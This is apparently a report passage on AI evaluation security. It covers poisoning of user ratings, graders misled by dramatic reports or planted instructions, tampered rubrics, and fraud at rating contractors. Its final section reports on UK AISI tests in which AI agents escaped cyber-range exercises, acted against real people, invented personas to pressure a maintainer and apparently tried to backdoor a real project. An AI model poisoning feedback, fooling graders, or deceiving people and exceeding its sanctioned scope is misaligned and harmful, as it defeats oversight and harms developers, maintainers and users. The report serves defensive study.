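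Other reward signals may counteract the change. In its more cautious version, Meta gave hearts a weight of 0.1, compared with 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety. A safety score might penalise a dangerous answer but would be less likely to catch a harmless-looking error about a company's share price.

Honest ratings should also counter an attack better when they concern the same subject. If thousands of people ask about a common painkiller, some will press thumbs-down on a wrong dose. Few people ask about a rare medicine, so few honest ratings would offset the false ones. The experiment didn't test this, because its honest ratings came from a general dataset.

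The number of false ratings an attacker would need in a large product is uncertain. One per cent of Meta's million examples would be 10,000 ratings, which is a lot of work for one person. If only the number of false ratings matters, 100 might be enough. Hillel and colleagues' experiments used at most about 10,000 ratings, so they can't show how many a large product would require.

The researchers varied the number of false and honest ratings, the subject, the training method and the form of the test. They didn't test a separate reward model, a commercial product or any defence, and they acknowledge that companies may have safeguards they couldn't examine. Their results are good evidence of a weakness in training directly on ratings, but much weaker evidence that one person could change what ChatGPT or Claude tells everyone.

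### Why odd ratings are hard to remove

A developer who removes ratings that look wrong may also remove honest ones, which often look wrong too. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied what people wrote to chatbots after receiving an answer. Praise was rare, and the requests that led to it were slightly more toxic than average. In conversations collected through Chatbot Arena, many of the people who praised the model did so to encourage it while trying to jailbreak it.

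Liu and colleagues also used KTO to train two small models on this praise and criticism. On a set of difficult questions, one model got worse and the other improved or stayed about the same. The feedback was in words, which usually contain more information than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

Many complaints apply only to the person who makes them. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, give the example of someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then complains that it should have been vegan. They used a model to sort real complaints, and it classified only 47.9 per cent as ones that should apply to everyone who asked the same question.

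The complaints were still useful. Don-Yehiya and colleagues prompted two models to improve answers that users had criticised. The larger model fixed the problem 89 per cent of the time when given the complaint and 70 per cent of the time without it. For the smaller model, the figures were 53 and 26 per cent.

The team then took cases where only the model that had seen the complaint fixed the problem, and asked an automated grader to choose the better answer. It chose the corrected one in 34 per cent of cases for the larger model and 54 per cent for the smaller. These figures are rough, because the grader could also call a tie and human checkers agreed only weakly with the method used to decide whether an answer was fixed. But they suggest that a developer who discarded every complaint a grader disagreed with would lose many true ones, especially about faults that models can't find themselves.

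A filter based on majority opinion has a similar problem. If 500 parents like the answer that doubles a child's dose and three pharmacists object, the filter would remove the pharmacists' ratings as outliers and keep the ratings that reward the error.

### Safeguards that keep the complaints

Limiting how many ratings from one account can enter the training data would have little effect on honest users. If a developer used at most five ratings per account on any one subject, an attacker would need 20 accounts to supply 100. Attackers can do this with fake accounts, as they can on Arena, so the limit would mostly stop casual attackers. The developer could still read every rating as a complaint, even if it trained on only a few from each account.

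Limits are more useful if the developer records where each rating came from. Once it finds one false rating, it can look for others from the same account and remove them together. Privacy rules can make this difficult. Anthropic separates ratings from users' identities before using them and doesn't combine them with users' other conversations. This protects people who rate an answer about their health, but it could also hide that 100 ratings came from one person.

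A developer could replace the account name on each rating with a random code and let only a small security team match codes to accounts. Researchers could then count and remove ratings from one account without learning whose it is. Anthropic's help pages don't mention whether it keeps such a code. The code is probably the most valuable of the safeguards considered here, because the developer needs it to enforce limits and to undo an attack.

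Developers could also hold back ratings from unusual conversations, such as those in which the model mainly repeats a statement from the user's message. This would probably catch many of the ratings in *LLM Hypnosis*, but also ratings from honest people who ask a chatbot to edit a paragraph or play a character, so a person should review a sample before anyone deletes them. The check would work less well for code, because programmers routinely specify what their code should contain.

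To find out what a set of ratings has done, a developer can train one model with it and another without it. Meta's experiment shows how informative this can be. It compared three versions that differed only in the weight they gave to hearts, each on about a million messages from real users:

| Weight given to hearts | Change in hearts received | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.72% |
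| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% |

People often add a heart at the end of a conversation, so the model learned to say goodbye, sometimes over and over to someone who was still talking. Han and colleagues found this partly by reading the model's answers, which they say isn't practical on a large scale.

A planted claim about one obscure subject would be much harder to find than a habit of saying goodbye. To look for one, the developer can ask both models plain questions about the subjects mentioned in the suspect ratings and compare the answers. It should also test the final model, since OpenAI's changes had each looked beneficial before it combined them.

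Each of Meta's training runs took 256 high-end graphics processors one to two days, so few developers would repeat a run for every batch of ratings. Hillel and colleagues trained their small models in under an hour on one such processor. A developer could first screen suspicious batches on a small model, then run the full comparison only on batches that change the small model's answers.

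## Automated graders misled by what they read

Few users rate a chatbot's answers, and specialists are expensive, so developers use language models for much of the grading. An automated grader can sort fault reports, decide whether a model gave a harmful answer, or choose the better of two answers to produce preference data. Much of the text it reads comes from outsiders. This text can change a score even when it contains no hidden instructions, and sometimes even when the writer didn't mean to mislead anyone.

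### Where outside text reaches a grader

The most direct way to mislead an automated grader is through the material it scores, such as a bug report. Cline's triage model took actions after reading a hostile report. A grader that can only return a number is safer, but the number may still be wrong.

An outsider might also contribute questions or reference answers to a public test set that developers download. A grader that compares responses with a false reference answer will mark down every model that gets the question right.

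The grader also follows scoring instructions, often called a rubric, that describe a good answer. Contractors may help write these instructions, and some developers use software to revise them based on past mistakes. A developer may also train the grader on examples of graded work, which can include text from the web and labels from hired workers.

### How eight models scored 240 bug reports

Feng, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Narratives Mislead*, tested whether language models could judge the severity of reports sent to Huntr, a bounty platform for AI software. They chose 240 public reports whose severity the vendor and the reporter had agreed on. The eight models ranged from small ones that a company can run on its own computers to GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. They tried four prompts: a plain request for a score, and the same request with reasoning steps, with one worked example, and with both.

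The scores follow CVSS, a public standard that runs from 0 to 10. An assessor rates eight properties of a flaw, such as whether the attacker needs an account and how much confidential data the flaw exposes, and a fixed formula turns the ratings into a score. A score below 4 is Low, and one of 7 or more is High or Critical.

The best combination of model and prompt assigned the right level to 49.6 per cent of the reports. Answering "Medium" every time would have been right for 39.2 per cent. Training a small model on about 4,000 other reports raised its accuracy to 56.3 per cent, but the team chose the training settings using the same 240 reports, so that figure is optimistic.

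Every combination overestimated at least 45 per cent of the reports, and the worst overestimated 91 per cent. The 45 per cent figure doesn't show a bias by itself, because an unbiased grader would score about half the reports too high. At least one combination underestimated 48 per cent of the reports.

The 25 low-severity reports provide better evidence. When the prompt included only a worked example, no model recognised more than one of them. Seven of the eight models also put too many reports in the High group, and one put 123 there instead of 77. An older kind of text classifier put most reports in the Medium group instead, so overrating severity isn't just what any weak grader would do.

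Feng and colleagues studied the models' reasoning on four reports and found three causes of their rating errors. The models treated possible consequences as if they had happened. For example, one report showed that an attacker could overwrite files and added that this might allow a deeper break-in. The agreed rating recorded no loss of confidential data, but every model that gave a usable answer rated that loss as high. The models also confused serious damage with damage that crosses a security boundary, which CVSS scores separately. When a report left out a detail, they assumed the worst.

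This helps explain why the models missed the low-severity reports. A low score requires a reason to believe nothing worse can happen, and reporters rarely give one. They have little incentive to, since bounties usually rise with severity. Polished writing doesn't help identify serious reports either, because anyone can now generate it, as Ding and colleagues point out in their survey of AI slop.

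The accuracy figures warrant some caution. The eight models are old by the standards of late 2026, and the team tested a much newer one, Claude Opus 5.5, on only four reports. Three came from the group whose reasoning the team had studied, and the fourth was new. Assessors can also disagree about severity. For three of the four reports, Huntr and the US government's vulnerability database gave different scores. The new report described a website that let people change an account's email address without entering the password. Claude assumed that an attacker could then take over the account, which the reporter hadn't claimed, and scored the flaw 6.1. Huntr made the same assumption and gave it 8.1, while the government database gave it 3.5.

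### Why one-sided errors change the order of repairs

Suppose a plainly written report deserves a 7 and a dramatic one deserves a 3.5. A grader makes random, independent errors, adding or subtracting 2 points with equal probability each time it scores a report. The dramatic report scores higher only if it gains 2 points and the plain one loses 2, which happens one time in four. If the grader scores both reports three times and the developer averages the results, the chance falls to one in 64.

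If the grader adds 4 points for dramatic writing, the lesser fault scores 7.5 and comes first every time. Averaging doesn't help, because the grader repeats the same error.

A grader's error does harm when it varies with how a report is written, because the reporter controls the writing. An error that added the same amount to every score would leave the order of the reports unchanged. Someone who wanted to delay the repair of a serious fault could report several trivial faults in alarming terms. The trivial faults would be real, so a check for false reports wouldn't remove them, and a calm report like the pharmacist's would move down the queue.

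### Accuracy on unfamiliar answers

Safety graders, the models that decide whether another model's answer is harmful, have a related problem. Researchers usually check them against human judgements on a fixed set of answers. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested them on answers that differ from that set. An attack may make a model write strangely, a new model may have an unfamiliar style, or the subject may be harder to judge, such as subtle propaganda rather than explicit violence.

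The researchers took 100 harmful requests from a standard test and used five kinds of attack on four open models. They supplied 2,370 of the 6,642 human labels, and hired workers who had passed a short quiz supplied the rest. The researchers reviewed 90 of the workers' assignments and agreed with the workers 95 per cent of the time on whether an answer was harmful.

To save effort, people labelled only answers that a first automated grader had flagged as harmful. They judged 5,205 of these, or 78 per cent, to be harmless. (The paper's text attaches that percentage to the harmful answers, but its counts and its description of the scores support this reading.)

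The researchers then tested four other graders on 2,746 answers, balanced so that guessing would be right half the time. On average, the graders did little better than guessing. One was right 45 per cent of the time on Llama-3.1-8B's answers to unaltered requests, and 58 per cent of the time when the answers came from a larger Gemma model. Making a grader stricter or more lenient didn't solve the problem. Another grader's chance of scoring a harmful answer above a harmless one ranged from 48 to 64 per cent, depending on the attack.

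These graders would probably do better in ordinary use, because the selection left out most plain refusals, which are easy to judge. The study also can't show how many harmful answers the first grader missed.

False alarms are still a serious problem in red-teaming, where researchers often count an attack as successful if the grader flags any one of many answers. If a grader wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless answers, 100 harmless answers have a 63 per cent chance of producing at least one false success. In one comparison, an attack that made up to 10,000 attempts per request looked the most effective, but it was the least effective once the researchers corrected for false alarms.

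### Attacks sorted by entry point

The severity and safety studies tested graders on material that nobody had written specifically to fool them, although one of the safety attacks did use a grader's scores to improve itself. Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026), in *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, surveyed research on the security of graders, including deliberate attacks. They examined 863 works and selected 45, eight of which dealt with attacks on graders. The main results, by entry point, are as follows:

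| Entry point | What the attacker changes | Largest or typical effect |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 1% of the examples | The attacker's own model gets about three times its proper score |
| Scoring instructions | The wording | Accuracy falls by up to 27.9 percentage points on material outside the usual check |
| Submitted text | Adds instructions to the grader | Succeeds 27–44% of the time on two older commercial models and 50–68% on open ones |
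| Submitted text | Adds odd characters or empty phrases | A grader accepts up to 80–90% of answers that contain no real work |

The training-data result assumes an attacker with considerable access. An attacker who could only plant text on the web raised scores by about 20 per cent. Text in a public test set would reach the grader in much the same way as a submitted answer, so the last two rows also apply to test-set text.

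Researchers ran nearly all these attacks on grading systems they set up themselves. One team also tested a commercial grader sold by Alibaba. Simple attacks on it failed, but a combination of methods raised the average score it gave from about 1.5 to more than 6. The survey catalogues experiments and doesn't include an attack by a real outsider on an AI developer's grader.

People have tried something similar in academic publishing, where some reviewers ask a language model to assess a manuscript. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) lists 18 papers that contained concealed instructions to such a model. It is less clear that the instructions worked. When *Publish to Perish* (2025) tested one, the model still mentioned weaknesses, and it would have given a favourable review without the instruction.

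*The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) reports that some AI reviewers are highly vulnerable to these instructions and others much less so. It also cites an experiment where rewriting papers without changing their scientific content raised their scores by 0.45 points on average. This resembles the problem with dramatic bug reports. Such rewriting is harder to police than hidden instructions because there is no hidden text to find and authors are allowed to improve their writing.

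### Why several graders make the same mistake

A developer might take a majority vote of several models. If three graders are each right 80 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 90 per cent of the time. If they all make the same errors, the majority will be right 80 per cent of the time, which is no better than one grader at three times the cost.

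Researchers estimate how many independent graders a panel is worth with this formula:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of graders and ρ is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if their mistakes are unrelated and 1 if they always make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) asked nine models from seven companies whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent graders. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case.

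Better models don't necessarily make more independent errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on pairs of answers. Each model chose the right answer 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent graders would have.

Models may err together because they learn from much of the same text, go through similar training and receive similar grading prompts. Nobody has established how much each contributes. Using models from different companies only partly solves the problem. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling, found error correlations of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference on their main test, with correlations of 0.40 among three Gemini models and 0.42 across companies.

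Mixing strong and weak models made the panel somewhat more independent. Adding five small open models to six leading ones doubled the effective number of independent models from 1.9 to 3.8, and majority accuracy rose from 90 to 91.5 per cent. But the three leading models from different companies reached 93.3 per cent on their own, so a developer shouldn't choose a panel for its independence alone.

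A panel of graders is more useful against an attack that works on only some models. In one experiment that Al Masoud and colleagues describe, committees of seven different models reduced the success rate of planted instructions to between 10 and 19 per cent. A panel is much less useful when every grader reads the same misleading account or follows the same altered rubric.

### Scoring from a specification

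A developer can reduce the influence of dramatic writing by making the grader answer fixed questions. Feng and colleagues recommend that the model rate only the eight CVSS properties and that ordinary software then calculate the score. This would at least remove arithmetic errors like those of two models that gave 9.8 for a set of ratings the formula scores as 10.

The team also replaced the free-form report with separate fields for what the demonstration showed, what the reporter said could follow, and what remained unknown. Claude Opus 5.5 gave this version of the email report a score of 4.2, down from 6.1. An earlier version, which stated that the reporter had not claimed an account takeover, scored 2.4, so small differences in wording still had a large effect on the score.

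The idea is promising, but the team tried it on only four reports, and a model filled in the fields. A dishonest reporter could exaggerate in those fields too. The developer could prevent some of this exaggeration by running the demonstration itself and recording the result. The grader should mark any important fact that remains unknown and pass the report to a person. CVSS wasn't designed for faults like the pharmacist's, so the developer would need its own questions, such as how far the recommended dose was from the correct one and how often the error recurred.

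### Protecting the scoring instructions

A specification, such as a grading rubric, helps only if nobody can change it without being noticed. Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, altered rubrics so that a grader performed as well as before on the usual benchmark but worse on other material. In the worst case, its accuracy at choosing the less harmful answer fell from 82.6 to 54.7 per cent. Human reviewers tended to prefer the altered rubrics to the originals, so reading them wouldn't have exposed the attack. Models trained on preference data produced with the altered rubrics also gave worse answers.

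The usual remedies did little. A majority vote among three graders recovered between 0.1 and 3.7 percentage points. Checking the rubric against a second benchmark helped in some cases but recovered nothing in the most severe one.

A developer should therefore protect a rubric as carefully as the code that decides whether a model is safe to release. It can limit who may edit the rubric, require a second person to approve changes, and keep every version. Before adopting a change, it can run the old and new rubrics on a sample of the material it intends to grade and have someone read the cases where the verdicts differ. The examples used to revise a rubric also need protection. Ding, Pang and colleagues steered their rewriting software by labelling correct verdicts as mistakes, and an outsider who supplied such examples might do the same without editing the rubric.

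The developer doesn't have to keep the rubric secret. CVSS is public, so reporters can see how a score is calculated and challenge a wrong one. Publishing the rubric does help people tailor reports to the grader, so the developer could publish the criteria and withhold the examples it uses to test them.

### Human checks on a random sample

People can measure a grader's errors by scoring a random sample of the same material without seeing the grader's verdicts. The sample should include items the grader passed as well as those it flagged, because any problems it missed are among the items it passed. The sample also has to be recent, because a grader's accuracy on last year's answers may not apply to a new model or attack.

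Human review of a grader's verdicts can correct a published figure. If a grader reports that 60 per cent of attacks succeeded and reviewers confirm only a third of those successes, a better estimate is 20 per cent, plus any successes the grader missed.

A random sample will usually reveal a general bias but will probably miss a rare attack. If a grader overrates 10 per cent of reports, a sample of 50 will almost certainly include at least one of them. If an attacker has manipulated five reports out of 10,000, a sample of 200 has only about a 10 per cent chance of including any. Developers can improve those odds by also checking the cases where a wrong score would do the most damage, such as reports that the grader recommends closing or test results that would clear a model for release.

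## Contractors and recruits who supply evaluation work

Developers need people to check automated graders, write scoring rules and attack new models, and they hire many of them through outside companies. Developers trust these companies to know who their contractors are, and they trust the contractors to do the work themselves and judge honestly.

### What developers buy

Mercor, a company in San Francisco, recruits doctors, lawyers, bankers and other specialists to help improve AI models. *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026) names Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta as customers. Mercor hired about 30,000 contractors in 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Kommersant's *ИИ-компанию Mercor обвинили в раскрытии персональных данных работников партнерам*. That figure covers training as well as evaluation, and the two are hard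 to separate because a doctor who compares two answers may be testing one model and producing preference data for the next.

Mercor and its rival Scale AI each have customers that compete with one another. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* reports that Scale AI has worked for Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that Mercor also hopes to win Chinese developers as clients. One dishonest contractor or one break-in at such a supplier could therefore affect several developers at once, as the faulty set-up at the testing firm Irregular did.

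Mercor does not tell its contractors whose model they are training, according to Futurism's *Companies Just Learned a Brutal Lesson About Training AI*. This makes it harder for a rater to favour a particular company, but it also prevents a contractor who notices a dangerous fault from warning the developer directly.

### The breach at Mercor

In March 2026 hackers got into Mercor through LiteLLM, a free software library that connects applications to AI models. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) traces the probable route back to Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM ran on its own code. Attackers who had compromised Trivy apparently obtained a LiteLLM maintainer's credentials. On 24 March they used those credentials to upload two malicious versions of the library to PyPI, the public registry for Python software.

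The two versions were available for about 40 minutes. They searched any computer that installed them for passwords, access keys and cloud credentials, and sent what they found to the attackers. As in the attack on Cline, the attackers published straight to the registry, bypassing the project's normal release process. Customers who ran LiteLLM's official packaged version were unaffected because it specifies the exact version of each component and so didn't fetch the new release. LiteLLM has since replaced its maintainers' credentials and separated its build and release systems more strictly.

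Mercor confirmed about a week later that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected. It was the first to say so publicly, according to the SANS Internet Storm Center (2026). Mercor said it had contained the incident and brought in outside investigators, but it didn't answer Nolan's questions about what the thieves had taken.

The extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have about four terabytes of Mercor's data. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) lists 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and roughly three terabytes of recorded interviews and identity documents. Smalley's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack* reported the group's claim as only hundreds of gigabytes. Lapsus$ published samples, which appeared to include Slack messages, internal tickets and videos of contractors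 talking to Mercor's AI systems. Mercor's statements that spring confirmed neither figure. It is unclear how Lapsus$ got the data, since researchers attribute the LiteLLM attack to a different group, TeamPCP.

Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely. OpenAI investigated but kept its projects running, and Anthropic had made no public comment by early April. Pausing work limits what a supplier can leak in the future but doesn't recover what thieves have already copied.

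None of these accounts mentions an altered rating, scoring rule or test result. The public record shows only that outsiders may have read evaluation material. But someone with stolen credentials can sometimes change files as well as copy them, so a careful customer would check its own saved copies of instructions and results against the supplier's current versions.

### What stolen scoring rules could be used for

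The Next Web, citing Wired, says the breach may have exposed how Mercor's clients select data and tell contractors to label it. TechInformed's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to compromised LiteLLM packages* reports that Mercor's help pages list Slack, Airtable and Notion as tools projects can use. Scoring instructions could plausibly be in any of these, but nobody has shown publicly that the thieves obtained them.

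For example, a set of grading rules might award answers about a child's medicine dose one point each for asking the child's age, stating the unit of weight and advising the parent to check with a pharmacist. A rival that obtained these rules could train a model to always do all three, and the model could still confuse pounds with kilograms and get full marks. A lazy contractor could use the same rules to write model answers that pass review without working out the dose.

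Adding a point for the correct dose would help even if everyone knew the rules, because the only way to earn that point is to get the dose right. Test questions are harder to protect. If they are stolen, a model can memorise the answers, so the developer has to replace them. The developer also has to replace any stolen check items seeded among a rater's tasks, because a dishonest rater who recognised them could answer them properly and falsify the rest.

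### Workers hired under false names

Someone who wants access to a developer or its suppliers can also apply for a job. North Korea has thousands of people doing this, mostly for the salary. They take remote jobs under false identities and send their pay home to fund the country's weapons programmes, according to *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026), published by IC3, the FBI's centre for reporting internet crime. Naharnet's *US, allies warn N. Korean IT workers funding country's weapons program* (2026) reports that the United States and ten allies issued the alert on 31 July.

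These workers forge documents or use images of other people's documents, and some pay a local stand-in to attend the interview. When the employer sends a laptop, an accomplice keeps it running at a local address so the worker can control it from abroad.

The security company CrowdStrike counted more than 320 companies that North Korean IT workers had infiltrated in 12 months, up 220 per cent, according to Gerut (2025) in *North Korean IT worker infiltrations exploded 220% over the past 12 months*. Axios' *How North Korea's IT army is hacking the global job market* describes the same figure as 320 incidents, so the figure may not be an exact count of employers. Help Net Security's *Elite members of North Korean society fake their way into Western paychecks* (2026) puts the workers' combined income at about $500 million a year, while the US Treasury's figure for 2024 was nearly $800 million,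 according to Baker McKenzie's *Multiple governments issue joint alert on North Korean IT workers*.

The evidence about AI companies consists mostly of job applications. In *North Korea's IT Workers expand beyond US big tech*, a study for Okta, which sells login software, Conant and Tilley (2025) linked over 130 false identities to more than 6,500 first interviews at some 5,000 companies. They found a marked rise at AI-focused organisations from mid-2023. At most 10 per cent of the candidates reached a second interview. Conant and Tilley think the applicants were probably just going where the jobs were. Google has said it saw North Korean applicants. Digi24's *„Mini-armata” de angajați falși a lui Kim Jong Un a invadat Europa* reports that Amazon has blocked at least 1,800 such applicants since April 2024, with a growing share seeking AI jobs.

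None of these accounts names an AI developer or data supplier that hired one of the workers. This is weak evidence that none did, because employers have reason to keep quiet: they fear embarrassment and penalties for breaking sanctions. Nine security officials told Axios that every Fortune 500 company they had come across had hired one by accident. The Fortune 500 includes Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, but even if all four have hired such workers, the jobs may not have involved evaluating models.

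A worker who wants a steady salary has a reason to do the job well. When Google told one employer that it probably had a North Korean on staff, the employer replied, "You guys better be right, because that is my best guy." Some workers steal data or demand money when the employer tries to dismiss them. Others used false identities to get jobs at a blockchain company in Atlanta and took more than $900,000 in virtual currency, according to HSToday's *DOJ Cracks Down on North Korean Cybercrime Scheme Targeting U.S. Companies*. Conant and Tilley warn that access to AI systems could also let someone manipulate a model, but they give no example.

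### Rented accounts at a data supplier

Workers have hidden their identities from at least one data supplier simply by using other people's accounts. Reporters for AlgorithmWatch went undercover in Facebook and WhatsApp groups that trade accounts on Outlier, the platform where Scale AI's contractors work. Outlier pays according to the contractor's country, so someone in Kenya can earn more by working through a Canadian or Italian account and splitting the pay with its owner.

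One Kenyan told the reporters that he trained language models this way and that the Canadian owner gave him half. Another said Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts. These claims are hard to verify, and part of the market is fraud. The reporters paid $100 for an account, never received it, and got a demand for another $50.

Outlier says it checks every contributor's identity and looks for suspicious behaviour. The identity check confirms who opened the account, but the owner can then hand it to anyone. The people in these groups apparently wanted better pay, and the investigation found nobody trying to slant ratings. Someone who wanted to slant them could use the same market to acquire several accounts, as a dishonest voter might on Arena.

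### How buyers check the people and the work

Identity checks are the obvious defence. IC3's alert recommends inspecting documents closely and interviewing people in person. Its warning signs include several accounts sharing an identity document or internet address, or one account staying logged in for unusually long. But the alert warns that stand-ins will meet an employer in person. Conant and Tilley therefore advise employers to check identity again after hiring.

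A buyer can also test the work, whoever did it, for example by giving the same items to several raters and measuring how often they agree. The raw agreement rate can be misleading when most answers belong in one category. Suppose two raters read the same 1,000 answers and each flags 50 as dangerous, but they flag only five of the same answers. They agree on 910 answers, or 91 per cent, although they hardly agree about which ones are dangerous.

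Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Two people who each flagged 5 per cent of the answers at random would agree 90.5 per cent of the time. Kappa is therefore (0.91 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.05, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

A low kappa means that raters disagree, but it doesn't show who is wrong. The scoring rules may be vague, or a pharmacist may be the only one of three raters who spots a bad dose. A high kappa is worthless if one person controls both accounts. If that person holds two of the three accounts assigned to an item, they will always outvote the honest rater.

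Seeded check items avoid this problem because the buyer already knows the right answers. Suppose a rater falsifies 5 per cent of items at random and can't tell which ones are seeded. The chance that 60 seeded items include at least one falsified answer is:

1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 0.95

This 95 per cent chance makes the method look stronger than it is, because honest people make mistakes too. A rater who gets 3 per cent of items wrong by accident has an 84 per cent chance of missing at least one of the 60. The buyer therefore has to allow some errors before it acts. In this example, the dishonest rater makes the same accidental mistakes as the honest one, and every falsified answer is wrong:

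| Seeded items | Wrong answers that trigger a review | Honest raters flagged | Dishonest raters flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5 or more | 3.4% | 51% |
| 240 | 13 or more | 3.0% | 94% |

If the buyer tests raters with 60 items whose answers it already knows, it would miss nearly half of the dishonest ones. It would also flag about 1,000 of 30,000 honest contractors, so it should look more closely at a person's work before dismissing them for failing the test. Using 240 items is much better, but at three minutes per item, the buyer pays every rater for 12 hours of testing.

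### A rater who falsifies one rare kind of item

Someone who wanted to hide a particular danger would falsify only the grades that could reveal it. Suppose a rater grades 2,000 answers, ten of which explain how to break into a company's network, and marks all ten as harmless. Only 0.5 per cent of the grades are false, so the overall score barely changes, but the score for network attacks, which might decide whether the developer releases the model, is completely wrong.

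If the 60 seeded items have the same mix of subjects as the real ones, the chance that at least one concerns network attacks is 1 − 0.995^60, or about 26 per cent. The buyer would need roughly 600 seeded items to raise that chance to 95 per cent. Even then, a single wrong answer would look like an ordinary mistake.

Seeding the important subjects separately takes far less work. With ten check items on network attacks, this rater would get all ten wrong, while an honest one would have about a 0.3 per cent chance of missing three or more. The buyer could also have two other people grade the ten real answers, which would add 20 grades, compared with 4,000 for regrading every item this way.

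The developer still has to guess which subjects an attacker would choose. That is fairly easy for a safety test, because the developer knows which results would stop a release. It is much harder if a rater is lenient only when an answer mentions a certain company or is in a certain language.

### What monitoring costs honest contractors

A supplier could catch more shared accounts by recording its contractors' screens and faces as they work. But most of the people it recorded would be honest, and the recordings would be valuable to thieves.

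By late April 2026, Mercor faced at least seven class actions, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026). Contractors suing the company allege that it monitored their computers and shared the data with clients, and that a data breach exposed screenshots, interview recordings and facial biometric data. Mercor calls the claims speculative and says it complies with the law. The breach may also have exposed the names and Social Security numbers of more than 40,000 people.

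Scale AI faces similar accusations in Europe. *Why should Big Tech know what you're working on?* (Euronews, 2026) reported in October that the company was accused of spying on the people who train AI for it. The privacy group noyb filed five complaints over alleged tracking and biometric checks at Outlier, according to *On 27 October 2026 privacy group noyb filed five GDPR complaints* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), a post that ChatGPT wrote.

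Seeded items and overlapping assignments are easier to justify because they test the work and require no new personal information. They would also catch careless contractors whose identity documents are genuine. They can't show who is using an account, so suppliers still need some identity checks, especially for people who will see unreleased models or confidential tests. A supplier could require a short live check before such a project, record only whether the person passed, and delete the images. The supplier would then have less evidence if somebody disputed the result, but it would also hold much less personal data that could be stolen.

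Suppliers could also reduce demand for rented accounts by paying people in different countries more equally for the same work. This would raise suppliers' costs and wouldn't stop a saboteur, but it would leave fewer verified accounts for sale.

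## An AI agent that invented people to pressure a reviewer

An outsider who can't get hired or rent an account can still argue with decision-makers and invent supporters. In July 2026, an AI agent used this tactic on the maintainer of a small open-source program, although nobody had told it to deceive anyone. People had probably used it a few years earlier against xz Utils, a set of free file-compression tools.

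### The emails that hurried xz's maintainer

Many versions of the Linux operating system depend on xz, which Lasse Collin maintained as an unpaid hobby. Someone called Jia Tan first contributed to it in October 2021 (Cox, 2024, *Timeline of the xz open source attack*). Tan's early changes appear harmless even in hindsight.

In April 2022 someone writing as Jigar Kumar began complaining on the project's mailing list that Collin was too slow to accept Tan's work. In May someone writing as Dennis Ens asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version. Collin apologised, and in June he said he had long-term mental health problems. Ens replied that he was sorry but "the community desires more", and suggested that Collin hand over part of the project. On 29 June Collin wrote that Tan was practically a co-maintainer already.

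By the end of the year Tan could add code without anyone else's approval (see also The Intercept, 2024). In February 2024 Tan hid a backdoor, a secret way into a system, among xz's test files. On some versions of Linux it would have let the attacker run any command on a computer without logging in. Messages under more unfamiliar names then urged Debian, a widely used version of Linux, to adopt the new release. Andres Freund, a developer, discovered the backdoor and reported it in late March.

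The public emails show that people using these names pressured Collin. The claim that Kumar and Ens were invented is an inference. Cox calls it likely because many of the email addresses never appeared anywhere else on the internet, even in leaked data. Securelist, the security company Kaspersky's research site, is more definite and describes the identities as fictitious. Cox's timeline doesn't identify who controlled them.

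The effect of the emails is also uncertain. Cox thinks they worked. But Collin first mentioned a bigger role for Tan on 19 May, before the harshest messages, and said he had too little time for the project. The pressure may have sped up a decision he was already considering. Tan's months of useful work probably mattered at least as much, since Collin would have had little reason to share control with a stranger who had contributed nothing.

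### Thirty-four hours against a small project

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced AI models. In July 2026 it was testing seven of them on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent tries to break in and find protected data. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), some agents went beyond the exercise between 25 and 28 July and acted against real people and organisations.

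| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

These figures don't show how often each model would do this elsewhere. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) points out that AISI hasn't established that it tested the two models under matching conditions. One Mythos agent took most of the actions. The runs also affected one another, because an agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub that later agents found and used.

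AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. It had also switched off the filters that Anthropic and OpenAI use to block dangerous cyber requests, because it wanted to measure the models' full ability. The public can't use the models in this form. No outsider directed the agents.

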